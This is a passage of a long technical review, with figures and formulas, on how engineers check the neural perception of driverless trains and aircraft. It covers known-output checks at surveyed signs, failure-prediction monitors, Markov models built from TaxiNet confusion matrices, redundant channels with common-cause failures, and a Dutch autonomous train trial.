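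A known output removes this limit for fixed objects. The computer compares each sensor system with the survey, so it can identify all three as faulty even if they agree. But the survey does not contain the deer, so the computer still needs to compare the sensor systems with each other for moving objects.

Comparing sensors can also reveal that one is misaligned, but choosing the threshold for an alarm can be hard. *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning* (2024) describes simulations in which a score of conflict between sensors rose with the size of the calibration error in all five environments tested. A score above 0.1 counts as a degraded system, but one scene produced 0.07 with correctly aligned sensors because they could not measure that environment well. Engineers know where a surveyed sign should appear, so they can attribute a shift to the camera if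 the train's position and heading are accurate enough.

### Comparing each moment with the last

A monitor can also compare outputs over time. If an object is 50 m ahead in one frame and 20 m ahead a tenth of a second later, at least one distance is wrong, since nothing on a railway moves that fast. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) combine these motion checks with checks against lidar data to find errors in distance and speed without running a second complete perception system.

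Monitoring consistency between frames complements the checks at signs because it can catch a momentary error anywhere on the line, such as an output of "60" in one frame and "80" in all the others. It cannot catch an error that is the same in every frame, such as a network repeatedly missing the same person or a camera that has pointed one degree too far left since departure. Surveyed signs can expose the turned camera, but not the missed person.

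### Learning to predict failures

Another approach is to train a second network to predict when the first one will fail. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) did this for a lidar network that detects road users. Their monitor uses summary statistics of the network's internal values over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds, so it is not a black-box method. They tested it on 6,019 frames from 150 driving scenes. In 918 of those frames, the lidar network had missed at least one road user within 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side, or placed it more than 3 m from its true position.

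When Yatbaz and colleagues set the monitor to catch 95% of these frames, it also raised an alarm in 75.9% of the frames without an error. A version that used only one frame at a time raised one in 81.8%. From their figures, the chance of an error in a frame was 15% overall, about 18% after an alarm and about 4% after no alarm. The absence of an alarm is therefore useful evidence, but a train that slowed down at every alarm would hardly ever run at full speed. They describe the monitor as a low-overhead additional signal, not as a safety guarantee on its own.

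A variant of the monitor designed to predict errors 2.5 seconds ahead raised false alarms in 87.1% of error-free frames at the same 95% setting. A train would need much earlier predictions to stop in time.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) focuses on people that an object detector misses. Its monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same image by DINO, a general-purpose image network, and treats a poor match as a warning. The monitor rejects images in which it predicts a missed person but does not correct the detections, so the vehicle has to respond in some other way, such as by slowing down.

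With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. It still missed about one person in six in the accepted images. On images with rain, snow or fog, the same setting raised the share found only from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the monitor helped much less in bad weather, when a railway would most want a warning. These figures are not estimates for a train, because the images were photographs of everyday scenes, not recordings from a vehicle.

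A check at a surveyed sign covers far fewer situations than these monitors, but a disagreement there has fewer possible explanations. Sign checks also let engineers test the monitors in ordinary service. They can check whether a monitor raised an alarm when the network misread a sign, and count the false alarms raised when it read a sign correctly. However, if the network misreads one sign in 1,000, a train would produce an error only about every 17 journeys.

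Such examples can also serve as training data. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) train failure predictors without human labels by using disagreements between a robot's sensors as evidence of errors. A survey would supply more reliable labels for fixed objects, though a predictor trained only on signs may learn little about people. The labels would also be circular on a train that locates itself by comparing detected masts and platform edges with a map, as the Hamburg test train of Digitale Schiene Deutschland does.

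A monitor can also learn which places are difficult. Rahman and colleagues describe work by Gurău and colleagues, who predicted how well a robot would detect pedestrians from its earlier visits to the same location, and let it drive autonomously only where the predicted performance was good enough. A railway could do the same for its signs, and slow trains down near those that earlier trains often misread. This would give some protection against misreadings that recur at one place, which a pass at the previous sign cannot rule out.

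## How do error rates at known positions become the probability of a safe run?

A perception error causes harm only through what the vehicle does next. Suppose a train is travelling at 100 km/h with a camera that takes 25 pictures a second. If the network misses a person on the track in one picture but detects them in the next, the train starts braking about 1.1 m later than it could have. If the network misses the person in 100 pictures in a row, the train starts braking about 111 m later, which may leave too little distance to stop. To calculate the probability of a safe run from an error rate, engineers also need to know how likely one error is to follow another and how the vehicle responds to them.

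### Two errors in a row

Suppose a vehicle takes 100 readings on a run, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and comes to harm if two consecutive readings are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that both readings in a given consecutive pair are wrong is $0.01^2$, or one in 10,000. There are 99 such pairs, so the chance of harm is about 1%.

Now suppose that another error follows each error with a probability of 0.8. To keep the overall error rate at 1%, an error must follow a correct reading with a probability $a$ that satisfies

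$$0.01 = 0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99\,a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \approx 0.2\%.$$

A new series of errors then begins about 0.2 times per run, and four in five of these series last for at least two readings. A run therefore has about 0.16 harmful series on average, and the chance of at least one is about 15%.

| Over 100 readings | Independent errors | Errors that tend to persist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1 | 1 |
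| Chance of no error at all | 37% | 81% |
| Chance of two errors in a row | 1% | 15% |

The error rate is the same in both columns. An engineer who chose the system with the larger share of error-free runs would choose the one that is 15 times as dangerous.

On a real vehicle, harm rarely follows a fixed number of errors. An error changes the steering or the speed, which changes what the camera records next, and a later correct output may reverse the error's effect. Engineers therefore need a model of this whole loop to calculate the probability of a safe run.

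### TaxiNet's confusion matrix

TaxiNet, an experimental network developed by Boeing, guides an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. It estimates from a camera picture how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees its heading differs from the centreline's direction. A controller uses both numbers to steer. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway. The analysis uses 11,108 pictures from Boeing, each with a known offset and heading, so each one serves as a known-output check.

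They divided the offset into five cells, each 3.2 m wide, and the heading into three: left, straight (within about 11.7 degrees) and right. The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 m from the centreline, which puts it off the taxiway, or if its heading is off by more than 35 degrees, from which it would be hard to manoeuvre. They then counted how often TaxiNet's output for each true cell fell into each of the cells. The resulting table of counts is a *confusion matrix*. For the offset, it gives these percentages:

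| True cell | Output: far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left (4.8 to 8 m) | 25.4% | 36.4% | 38.2% | 0 | 0 | 398 |
| Left (1.6 to 4.8 m) | 0.4% | 36.8% | 62.6% | 0.1% | 0 | 2,693 |
| Centre (within 1.6 m) | 0 | 1.0% | 84.2% | 14.8% | 0 | 4,084 |
| Right (1.6 to 4.8 m) | 0 | 0.1% | 33.9% | 65.8% | 0.2% | 3,304 |
| Far right (4.8 to 8 m) | 0 | 0 | 24.0% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 629 |

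TaxiNet's output is in the correct offset cell for 62.4% of all pictures, but its accuracy varies with the aircraft's position. When the aircraft is close to the left edge, the output is correct only a quarter of the time, and 38% of the time it is "centre", which does not prompt the controller to steer back. The heading output is correct 95.7% of the time when the aircraft is heading left, compared with 51.6% when it is heading right. When the aircraft is heading straight, the output is "left" 30.4% of the time.

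### From the matrix to the edge of the taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues put these percentages into a Markov model, which consists of a set of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to the others. The probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the aircraft got there. Here, a state is a combination of true offset cell and true heading cell. Each step of the model has three parts:

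1. The model draws an offset and a heading output at random, using the percentages for the true cells.
2. The controller chooses from these outputs whether to steer left, steer right or go straight on.
3. The aircraft moves to a new cell according to a simple rule. For example, if it is in the centre cell heading straight and steers right, it ends up in the right cell heading right.

This model represents the camera and the network only as percentages, so its size doesn't depend on the network's parameter count. Building it requires only black-box access.

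The published percentages are enough to follow the aircraft's most likely route off the taxiway. It starts in the centre cell, heading straight. With a probability of 26.6%, the controller wrongly steers right, nearly always because the heading output is "left". The aircraft is now in the right cell, heading right, and should steer left, but with a probability of 19.9% it goes straight on into the far right cell. There it goes straight on again with a probability of 17.2% and leaves the taxiway. The probability of the whole route is

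$$0.266 \times 0.199 \times 0.172 \approx 0.91\%.$$

The mirror-image route on the left has a probability of only 0.0055%, because the network is much better at detecting that the aircraft is heading left. These are the only two ways to leave the taxiway within three steps. The chance of exceeding 35 degrees in the same three steps is about 1.7%. Longer runs have too many routes to follow by hand, so PRISM, a program that analyses such models, adds up their probabilities. For one of the models, this took less than 0.1 seconds with a run length of 30.

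Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects a picture if certain units inside the network have values that often go with errors. The aircraft then takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The check accepted 82.1% of the pictures. Among those, the share with the correct offset cell rose from 62.4% to 65.8%, and the share with the correct heading cell rose from 70% to 76%. This modest gain in accuracy cuts the probability of the route off the right-hand side by more than half, from 0.91% to 0.39%, because all three of its steps become less likely.

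The analysis rests on two stated assumptions, that the distribution of pictures stays fixed over time and that the test pictures are independent draws from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues call relaxing them a challenging task for future research. The model also assumes that, given the true cell, each output is independent of the previous one. If a shadow on the taxiway makes the heading output "left" in one picture, the model draws the next output independently, even though the shadow is still there. The model treats the check's results as independent too, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million, but ten pictures taken into a low sun may all fail the check for the same reason.

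### Bright and dark pictures

Lighting is one reason errors persist, so *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet outputs the correct heading cell for 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft is in the centre cell heading straight, TaxiNet outputs "centre, heading left" for 621 dark pictures and the correct cells for 499. For bright pictures, the counts are 44 and 964. Much of the 30.4% that starts the route off the taxiway therefore comes from dark pictures.

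They built a separate confusion matrix for each kind of lighting, this time counting offset and heading as a pair, and put each matrix into its own Markov model. They then calculated the probability of failure, meaning an offset of more than 8 m or a heading of more than 35 degrees, over two stretches of 20 steps each. The aircraft starts in the centre cell heading straight with a probability of at least 90%, and they assumed the worst case for the remaining 10%.

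| Lighting on the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model uses one matrix for all pictures, as if the lighting changed at random between one step and the next. Its result is ten times the correct value for a bright run and little more than half the correct value for a dark one. If half of all runs were entirely bright and half entirely dark, the average would be 29%, so the pooled model may be roughly right about a whole year of operation. But an operator deciding whether to taxi tonight needs the figure for a dark run, which is 55%.

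The starting position also matters. If the aircraft probably starts on the far right instead of in the centre, the 3.0% for a bright run rises to 21.5%. This may explain why darkness is worse on the first stretch than on the second, since an aircraft that starts in bright light has time to correct a bad starting position.

An operator may not know in advance when the lighting will change. Watson and colleagues therefore derived a limit that holds for any order. They look for a set of starting conditions from which a single stretch fails with a probability of at most $\epsilon$, whatever the lighting, and after which an aircraft that has not failed is still within the set. The probability of failure over $k$ stretches is then at most

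$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k.$$

For bright stretches alone, $\epsilon = 0.01$ limits the risk over five stretches to 4.9%. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, $\epsilon = 0.306$ and the limit over five stretches is 84%. This limit is correct but not tight, so the true risk could be well below 84%.

They advise taking the high probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the model of the aircraft and controller is so coarse. The comparison between bright and dark seems more trustworthy than either number alone, since both use the same model. In their other case, a simulated model racing car with lidar, the method also showed where the weakness was. The car failed with a probability of up to 33.8% on four left-hand bends in a row, but only 6.9% on four right-hand ones.

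Separate matrices remove only the dependence that comes from a known condition, not the dependence caused by a dirty lens or a shadow that nobody has labelled. Engineers could extend the Markov model by recording in each state whether the previous output was right, and counting errors separately after right and wrong outputs. This is how they would find the 0.8 in the example with 100 readings. They would need unbroken sequences of pictures, because separate pictures show how often errors occur but not how long they last.

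### Carrying the uncertainty of the counts into the result

The percentages in a confusion matrix are estimates from a limited number of pictures. The 84.2% for the centre cell comes from 4,084 pictures and is accurate to about one percentage point. The 25.4% for the far left cell comes from only 398, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 21% to 30%. None of those 398 pictures produced the output "right", but the true probability could still be as high as 0.75%. The cells near the edge, where errors are most dangerous, have the fewest pictures, probably because a competent pilot is seldom there.

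Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called FACT to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the final probability of failure. This took much longer than the calculation without intervals, and they could not go beyond three steps within a two-hour limit. Even that required leaving out all transitions with a count of zero. In a smaller test, including those transitions hardly changed the interval, but that doesn't show that leaving them out would have little effect over a long run.

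An approach that takes less computation gives each percentage its own interval, then looks for the most dangerous combination of values within those intervals. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) includes an algorithm that computes an interval for every observed pair of true cell and output cell. Each interval has to be wider than usual because, with many intervals at 95% confidence, some would probably miss the true percentage.

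Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point out that even a correct interval for a cell can mislead, because it describes the average over the cell. One of their examples is an invented obstacle detector for a car whose probability of detection at a distance of $x$ metres is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.1(x-35)}}.$$

Within the cell from 30 to 40 m, the probability falls from 62% to 38%. With enough data, the cell's confidence interval shrinks to a narrow range around 50%, which is wrong for a car at either end. The method therefore widens each interval in both directions by the amount the probability varies within the cell, here about 24 percentage points. For a real detector, nobody knows the true curve, so the method estimates the variation by fitting a curve of this shape to the data. Small cells need less widening but contain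 fewer readings, so their confidence intervals are wider before this adjustment.

To get 95% confidence in the final result with ten cells, they compute each cell's interval at 99.5%. The chance that any of the ten is wrong is then at most $10 \times 0.5\%$, or 5%. They prove that, with the chosen confidence, the resulting range contains the true probability of a safe run, provided the fitted curve doesn't underestimate the variation.

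They tested the method on a car with automatic emergency braking in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a YOLO network as the detector. The car first approached an obstacle 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, which gave 181,000 readings for the model. It then approached another 500 times from 50 m away at 20 m/s, with the brakes active. It crashed in 330 of these runs, so the true chance of a crash was between 62% and 70% at 95% confidence. The ranges from the conservative model contained this interval for every cell size they tried. Models that used the measured percentages without intervals never contained the true value, and models with confidence intervals but no widening contained it only when the cells were small.

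This is good evidence that engineers should not put raw percentages into a Markov model, at least for a system that crashes two times in three. It is not yet known how the method performs when crashes are rare. In the experiment with the invented detector, the ranges were very wide for large cells. The intervals also treat the 181,000 readings as independent, but each approach contributes about nine successive pictures in a 5 m cell, and these are not independent.

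The widened intervals don't account for persistent errors either. In the example with 100 readings, an engineer might conservatively assume an error rate of 2% instead of 1%. With independent errors, the chance of two in a row would then be about 4%, still far below the 15% for persistent errors at the original 1%.

### Simulating the errors instead of the pictures

A Markov model needs to have few cells, so it is hard to include a curved road, other traffic or a detailed braking system. A driving simulator can include all of these, but its artificial pictures differ from real ones, so a network may make different errors on them. A *perception error model* lets the simulator run without pictures. It takes a few facts about the scene, such as the distance and type of an obstacle, and gives the probability that the real network would detect the obstacle. The simulator randomly generates a detection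 with that probability, or otherwise a miss, and passes the result to the vehicle's controller.

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) builds such a model for a detector trained on KITTI, a public collection of real traffic pictures. It uses 37,498 labelled obstacles, each described by 14 numbers for its type, position, rotation and how much of it was hidden. In the simulation, the car is following another at 70 km/h with a gap of 15 m when the car in front brakes abruptly. A gap below 2 m counts as a crash.

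In 10,000 ordinary simulations, the car never crashed. The paper therefore used *importance sampling*, which makes misses more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If the real probability of a miss is 1% and the simulation uses 50%, each simulated miss multiplies the weight of the run by $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$. The weight of a whole run is the product of such factors over all its steps. Using 50% everywhere produced many crashes, but through such unlikely sequences of misses that the estimated crash probability was near $10^{-48}$. The paper's own method learned to raise the probability of a miss only at the distances where a miss matters. After about 1,000 simulations for learning, 52 of the last 100 ended in a crash, and the estimated crash probability was $5 \times 10^{-15}$, with a standard error of nearly $4 \times 10^{-15}$.

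Such a small number comes from multiplying many small probabilities, which is correct only if the misses are independent once the 14 numbers are given. Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate the difficulty of rare events with a detector that is right 99% of the time and causes a crash if it misses an obstacle in 20 successive pictures. With independent misses, the probability is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. If each miss is followed by another with a probability of 0.8, it is

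$$0.01 \times 0.8^{19} \approx 0.00014,$$

or about one in 7,000. No amount of simulation would reveal the difference, because the simulator draws its misses from the same model.

Their central assumption is that the model gives accurate probabilities, which they acknowledge may be false because the 14 numbers leave out the weather, the time of day and reflections from the road. Their test of the model supports this concern. Given one detected and one missed obstacle, the model assigned the detected one the higher probability of detection in 77.7% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the unexplained variation may be chance, but weather and light persist across many pictures and would make misses persist too. The model also leaves out false detections, which could make a car brake for no reason.

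Perception error models are still useful for comparing controllers or finding the distances at which a miss is most dangerous. A probability like $5 \times 10^{-15}$ should not go into a safety case unless someone has measured how long misses last.

### Testing whole runs

Engineers can also leave the network in the loop and count complete runs. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, did this with a simulated Cessna and a different version of TaxiNet. The aircraft starts 5 m from the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees, and after 100 m it should be within 1 m of the centreline with a probability of at least 90%. The controller sets the steering angle in degrees to

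$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta,$$

where $p$ is the network's estimate of the offset in metres and $\theta$ its estimate of the heading error in degrees. Random errors in $p$ partly cancel each other out as the aircraft rolls along. But if the estimate is always 1 m too high, the controller settles on a path 1 m to one side of the centreline and stays there.

Estimating the probability to within 10 percentage points at 99.9% confidence took 381 runs and about two hours. The aircraft did not meet the requirement, and the limit would have to be 1.9 m instead of 1 m for 90% of the simulated runs to pass. The calculation counts only whole runs, so it doesn't need cells or an assumption about how errors follow one another within a run. But the simulation must still produce realistic sequences, and this one disturbed the images by adding random noise to every pixel, which is a poor substitute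 for a shadow or a dirty lens. Showing with 95% confidence that at most one run in a million fails would take about three million runs without a failure, or nearly two years at the same speed.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned model of the scene that includes randomness, so that the real network can run on generated pictures. For both taxiing and emergency braking, it compares the network's estimates on these pictures with its estimates on pictures held back from training. It carries out verification only for braking. To account for errors that persist across pictures, engineers would also have to compare sequences, because a generator can match each picture individually and still vary the light too quickly from one to the next.

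## How far can such checks carry the safety case of a driverless train?

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a driverless train, it must show that dangerous failures occur below a tolerable hourly rate. Checks at surveyed positions can supply part of this argument because railways have fixed routes and records of their equipment, and their trains pass the same signals many thousands of times. The checks provide little evidence about people and objects on the track, because surveys don't list them.

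Today's driverless metros mostly avoid this problem. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* that such trains have run for years, in Paris since 1998, but their lines keep the public off the track. A train without staff on an open line has to detect obstacles itself.

A train gathers far more evidence about sign reading than about obstacle detection. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) assumes that a freight train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its sensor data, twice in 24 hours. On the example line, a train reads about 50 signs an hour, or 1,200 in 24 hours, which is 600 for each such event.

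### Errors in the failure budget

Engineers normally treat software as deterministic. It can contain mistakes, but they control these through a strict development process rather than assigning them a failure rate. They can therefore use the budget for random dangerous failures for the hardware.

Braband and Schäbe argue that this no longer works for a learned component, because it is a statistical model, like a straight line fitted to a set of points. Its outputs will be wrong with some probability, however carefully the developers work, and they want engineers to count that probability against the budget. They also warn against relying on a good overall score. In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four sets of points with nearly identical fitted lines and summary statistics. One set follows a curve, so a straight line is the wrong model. In another, a single outlier tilts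 the line, and in a third, one isolated point determines its slope. Developers of a learned component likewise have to show that the type of model suits the task, that the training data represent the service, and that they can detect outliers.

Their worked example is a classifier that receives one number and outputs "right" if it is above a threshold and "left" otherwise. Suppose only one mistake is dangerous, calling a left object "right". A level 1 function that acts on demand may fail in at most 10% of demands. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the classifier, and divide the classifier's share as follows:

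$$5\% = 2.5\% + 2 \times 1.25\%.$$

The 2.5% is for misclassified objects. The developers also have to estimate the mean and spread of the left objects from examples, and each 1.25% covers the chance that the confidence limit for one of these estimates is wrong.

If the mean and spread were known exactly and the values followed a normal distribution, the threshold would be 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. With estimates from 100 examples, the method raises the threshold to about 2.56, and with 1,000 examples to about 2.13. The higher threshold keeps the dangerous error within its limit, but the classifier labels more "right" objects as "left".

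This calculation depends on the normal distribution, and nobody has a comparable formula for railway images. Braband and Schäbe therefore propose a simpler challenge, in which points in a plane belong to two classes and come from an unknown model. If researchers cannot give a safety argument based on assumptions that engineers can check in practice, even for this problem, then at least some kinds of learning algorithm are unusable for safety functions.

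Tolerable failure rates for railways are usually given per hour, so engineers have to convert them to rates per obstacle before comparing them with a classifier's errors. Gleirscher and colleagues use a tolerable rate of $10^{-7}$ missed obstacles per hour, the upper limit for safety integrity level 3, because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. With one obstacle every 12 hours, this allows 1.2 misses per million obstacles. If half of that is reserved for hardware failures, the perception system may miss only 0.6 per million.

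### Six channels for a freight train

No single camera system comes close to this. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from published results that conventional image processing and neural networks both currently miss at least 2% of obstacles. They assume 4% for their calculation and then combine six such systems.

They also propose a method for estimating a network's miss rate, which requires access to its parameters:

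1. Divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's output.
2. Draw random images from a large collection of obstacles until every class has appeared at least once.
3. Suppose there is a further, hidden class of obstacles that the network always misses. Calculate how many more images are needed to find one with high probability, and continue drawing.

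If the extended test finds no missed obstacle, the engineers conclude, with a stated confidence, that no such class exists. The number of draws follows from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone has to buy to complete a set of cards. If class $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected number is

$$E = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - \prod_i \left(1-e^{-p_i x}\right)\right)dx.$$

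For ten equally common classes, this is about 29 images. Adding a hidden class that makes up one in 10,000 obstacles raises the number to about 10,000.

Gleirscher and colleagues suggest this method because counting misses takes too many images when the miss rate is small, but searching for a hidden class has the same limitation. A class that occurs once in 10,000 obstacles has a 5% chance of being absent from a random sample of 30,000, by the same rule of $3/n$. The method adds evidence that the test has reached every class of image that the network recognises as an obstacle. It also needs a random sample of obstacles on railway tracks, and nobody has a list of such obstacles to draw from.

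A limit of 4% is easy to demonstrate by comparison. If a system detects the obstacle in all 74 of 74 independent random images, engineers can claim at 95% confidence that it misses the obstacle in at most 4% of such images. The six-channel design is appealing because each channel needs only a modest test like this.

The channels are paired in modules, in which one channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network. The two channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. A simple program, the voter, reports an obstacle if either channel does. If both report one at different distances, the voter uses the shorter distance. If they disagree for a long time, it reports a fault.

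To check that they have considered every cause of a miss, Gleirscher and colleagues draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes. Here the event is the output "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. One branch covers disagreements between the two channels that the voter handles wrongly. The other covers simultaneous failures of both channels, in the sensors or in the software that interprets the images. They then put the probabilities into a Markov model. Sensor and voter faults hardly affect the result, so the module's miss probability is practically the product of the two channels' miss probabilities, $0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016$.

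With one obstacle every 12 hours, one module would miss about $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ obstacles per hour. (The paper prints $6 \times 10^{-5}$, which does not match its own formula.) This is more than a thousand times the tolerable rate. The full design has three modules and another voter, which brakes the train unless all three agree. The train then misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it:

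$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}.$$

This is nearly 300 times better than required, but false alarms also become more frequent. If each channel independently reported a non-existent obstacle once every 100 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

Shubinsky and colleagues accept frequent false alarms and let a remote operator cancel them by radio, for example when the train has stopped for a plastic bag. The operator's reaction then becomes critical to safety, and it depends on a stable picture and a good radio connection where the train has stopped. An operator who cancels many false alarms may also cancel a real alarm.

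### When the channels miss the same obstacle

The same multiplication leads to the claim that two independent inputs, each with $10^4$ hours between failures, together achieve $10^8$ hours. Each input has a probability of $10^{-4}$ of failing in a given hour, so both fail in the same hour with a probability of $10^{-8}$. But $10^4$ hours times $10^4$ hours is $10^8$ *square* hours, so the calculation also needs a duration. If each input fails at a rate $\lambda$ and stays failed for $\tau$ hours, joint failures begin at a rate of

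$$2\lambda^2\tau.$$

This gives one joint failure in $10^8$ hours if failures last half an hour, but one in about 2 million hours if a failed input stays unnoticed for 24 hours.

Shared causes weaken the safety case more than independent failures do. Suppose a fraction $\beta$ of each input's failures comes from causes that affect both inputs at once, such as the same patch of fog. These joint failures occur at a rate of $\beta\lambda$, which isn't reduced by the small probability that two independent failures coincide. The table applies this to the two inputs, with failures lasting half an hour, and to the freight train, where a shared cause makes all six channels miss the obstacle.

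| Share of failures with a common cause | Two inputs: hours between joint failures | Freight train: missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 0.01% | 50 million | $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 0.1% | 9 million | $3.3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1% | 1 million | $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 10% | 100,000 | $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |

If 1% of a channel's misses have a common cause, the two inputs achieve only 1% of the claimed $10^8$ hours, and the freight train misses 330 times as many obstacles as allowed. Adding a seventh or eighth channel with the same weakness would not help. The train can stay within the limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour only if at most about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses has a common cause.

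Gleirscher and colleagues expect bad weather to be the only unavoidable common cause of failure in the hardware, and rely on the cameras to recognise it. In fog, successive pictures look the same and show no clear shapes, while in snow they look like noise, so at least one channel should report a fault and stop the train. That seems plausible for dense fog. Such a check wouldn't help with a person in dark clothing at dusk, because nothing is wrong with the picture, yet all six channels may have difficulty detecting the person.

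The paper proposes a statistical test of independence for the two perception programs in a module. An algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's output, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The paper reports no results from this test, and it seems unsuitable. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test could find a relation even if their errors were independent. Conversely, two channels that rely on different pixels can both fail in the same poor light. Six channels also form 15 pairs, and independence within every pair would not guarantee that all six are independent together.

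The direct evidence comes from counting joint misses. To show at 95% confidence that the channels jointly miss at most 1.2 obstacles per million, engineers need about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss. At two obstacles a day, one train would need more than 3,000 years. Testing for joint errors therefore saves no time, as with two networks. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend combining cameras with radar and lidar as a further improvement. This is more promising than adding cameras, because darkness affects radar and lidar much less.

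Shubinsky and colleagues also doubt that redundant onboard cameras can reach the required safety, since nobody knows how long to test a system that keeps learning. Freezing the network removes that objection, but the cameras could still fail together from a common cause. They suggest comparing the onboard cameras' output with that of fixed trackside cameras, which may view the same object from the opposite direction. This gives a more independent check at places such as level crossings, but only where the railway has installed cameras.

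### Forty-nine runs between Hengelo and Enschede

*Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch trial of a driverless train in ordinary mixed traffic. The railway operator NS and the train manufacturer CAF adapted a passenger train and ran it without passengers between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. It completed 49 autonomous runs, covering about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes, with a safety driver on board. All runs took place in daylight, mostly in dry weather.

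In the first week, safety drivers had to take over when the timetables of other trains didn't match, when the train lost its position, when it failed to restart after a station stop, and when it approached obstacles. By the second and final week, the software was reasonably stable. The train kept to its timetable, coupled and uncoupled, and shut itself down. A remote driver in Utrecht could stop it and take control. Once the system had matured, safety drivers no longer had to intervene for obstacles.

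The observers reported no missed obstacle. People near the platform edge but behind the safety line caused false alarms, as did trains on the neighbouring track in bends. Most of the obstacles were buffer stops or trains waiting to be coupled, and the train stopped at least 15 m short of them. To test its reaction to people, the team had the train approach a mannequin on a track in the Enschede yard at least ten times, at 20 km/h in dry daylight. Ten independent successes show only, at 95% confidence, that the train would miss the mannequin at most 26% of the time. The mannequin wore an adult-size reflective vest, so the tests provide little evidence about children or people in dark clothes.

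Speed was a further limitation. In tests with the train standing still, the stereo camera detected people consistently up to 50 m away. Braakman and colleagues assume that the system takes one second to react and that the train then slows at 1.1 m/s², so it can stop within 50 m from 34 km/h but needs 247 m from 80 km/h. They give the maximum speed in the trial as 80 km/h in one place and 125 km/h in another. At either speed, the train could not have stopped for a person first detected at 50 m. They suggest considering a limit of about 30 km/h for the rest of the route, which would make such trains much slower than ordinary ones.

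Now suppose the whole trial had been free of errors and nobody had changed the software. The 95% limit on the error rate would be

$$\frac{3}{9.75} \approx 0.3 \text{ per hour},$$

which is about three million times the tolerable rate for the freight train. The next run would be free of error with a probability of at least $0.05^{1/49}$, or 94.1%. The actual evidence is weaker, because the early runs tested other versions of the software. If half of the driving time belonged to the final version, the limit would be 0.6 per hour.

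A trial of this length is still likely to reveal frequent faults. An error that occurs once an hour on average has a 99.99% chance of appearing at least once in 9.75 hours, and one that occurs once in ten hours has a 62% chance. The problems in the first week were frequent faults of this kind. A fault that occurs once in a thousand hours would probably not have appeared. The trial's designers had also deliberately left out failures and emergencies.

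The trial's images are also too similar to each other to support a claim about another railway. The team trained its obstacle detector on 8,835 images and validated it on 600, all of which came from tests with the same train. The detector still missed some distant obstacles and some people in crowds.

Buffer stops are a useful special case because they are both obstacles and fixed equipment. The train's software can compare a detected buffer stop's position with its digital map, so every arrival at the end of a track can serve as a known-output check. A railway could collect thousands of these checks in ordinary service, and they would test distance estimation and braking together. But they would all involve large, stationary objects in expected places.

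### Simulation from position and signal state

The German research project KI-LOK used known positions in a simulated shunting yard. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), by Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, describes the yard with a formal model, a mathematical description of the train's location and the state of every signal and set of points. At each step, a computer randomly picks a real photograph that fits this location and signal state and passes it to a YOLO network. The model contains the correct answer, so every step is a known-output check. The network's output also controls the train, which shows whether an error leads to danger. After each photograph, the train moves on with a probability of 75%. Otherwise, something in the yard changes, such as a signal.

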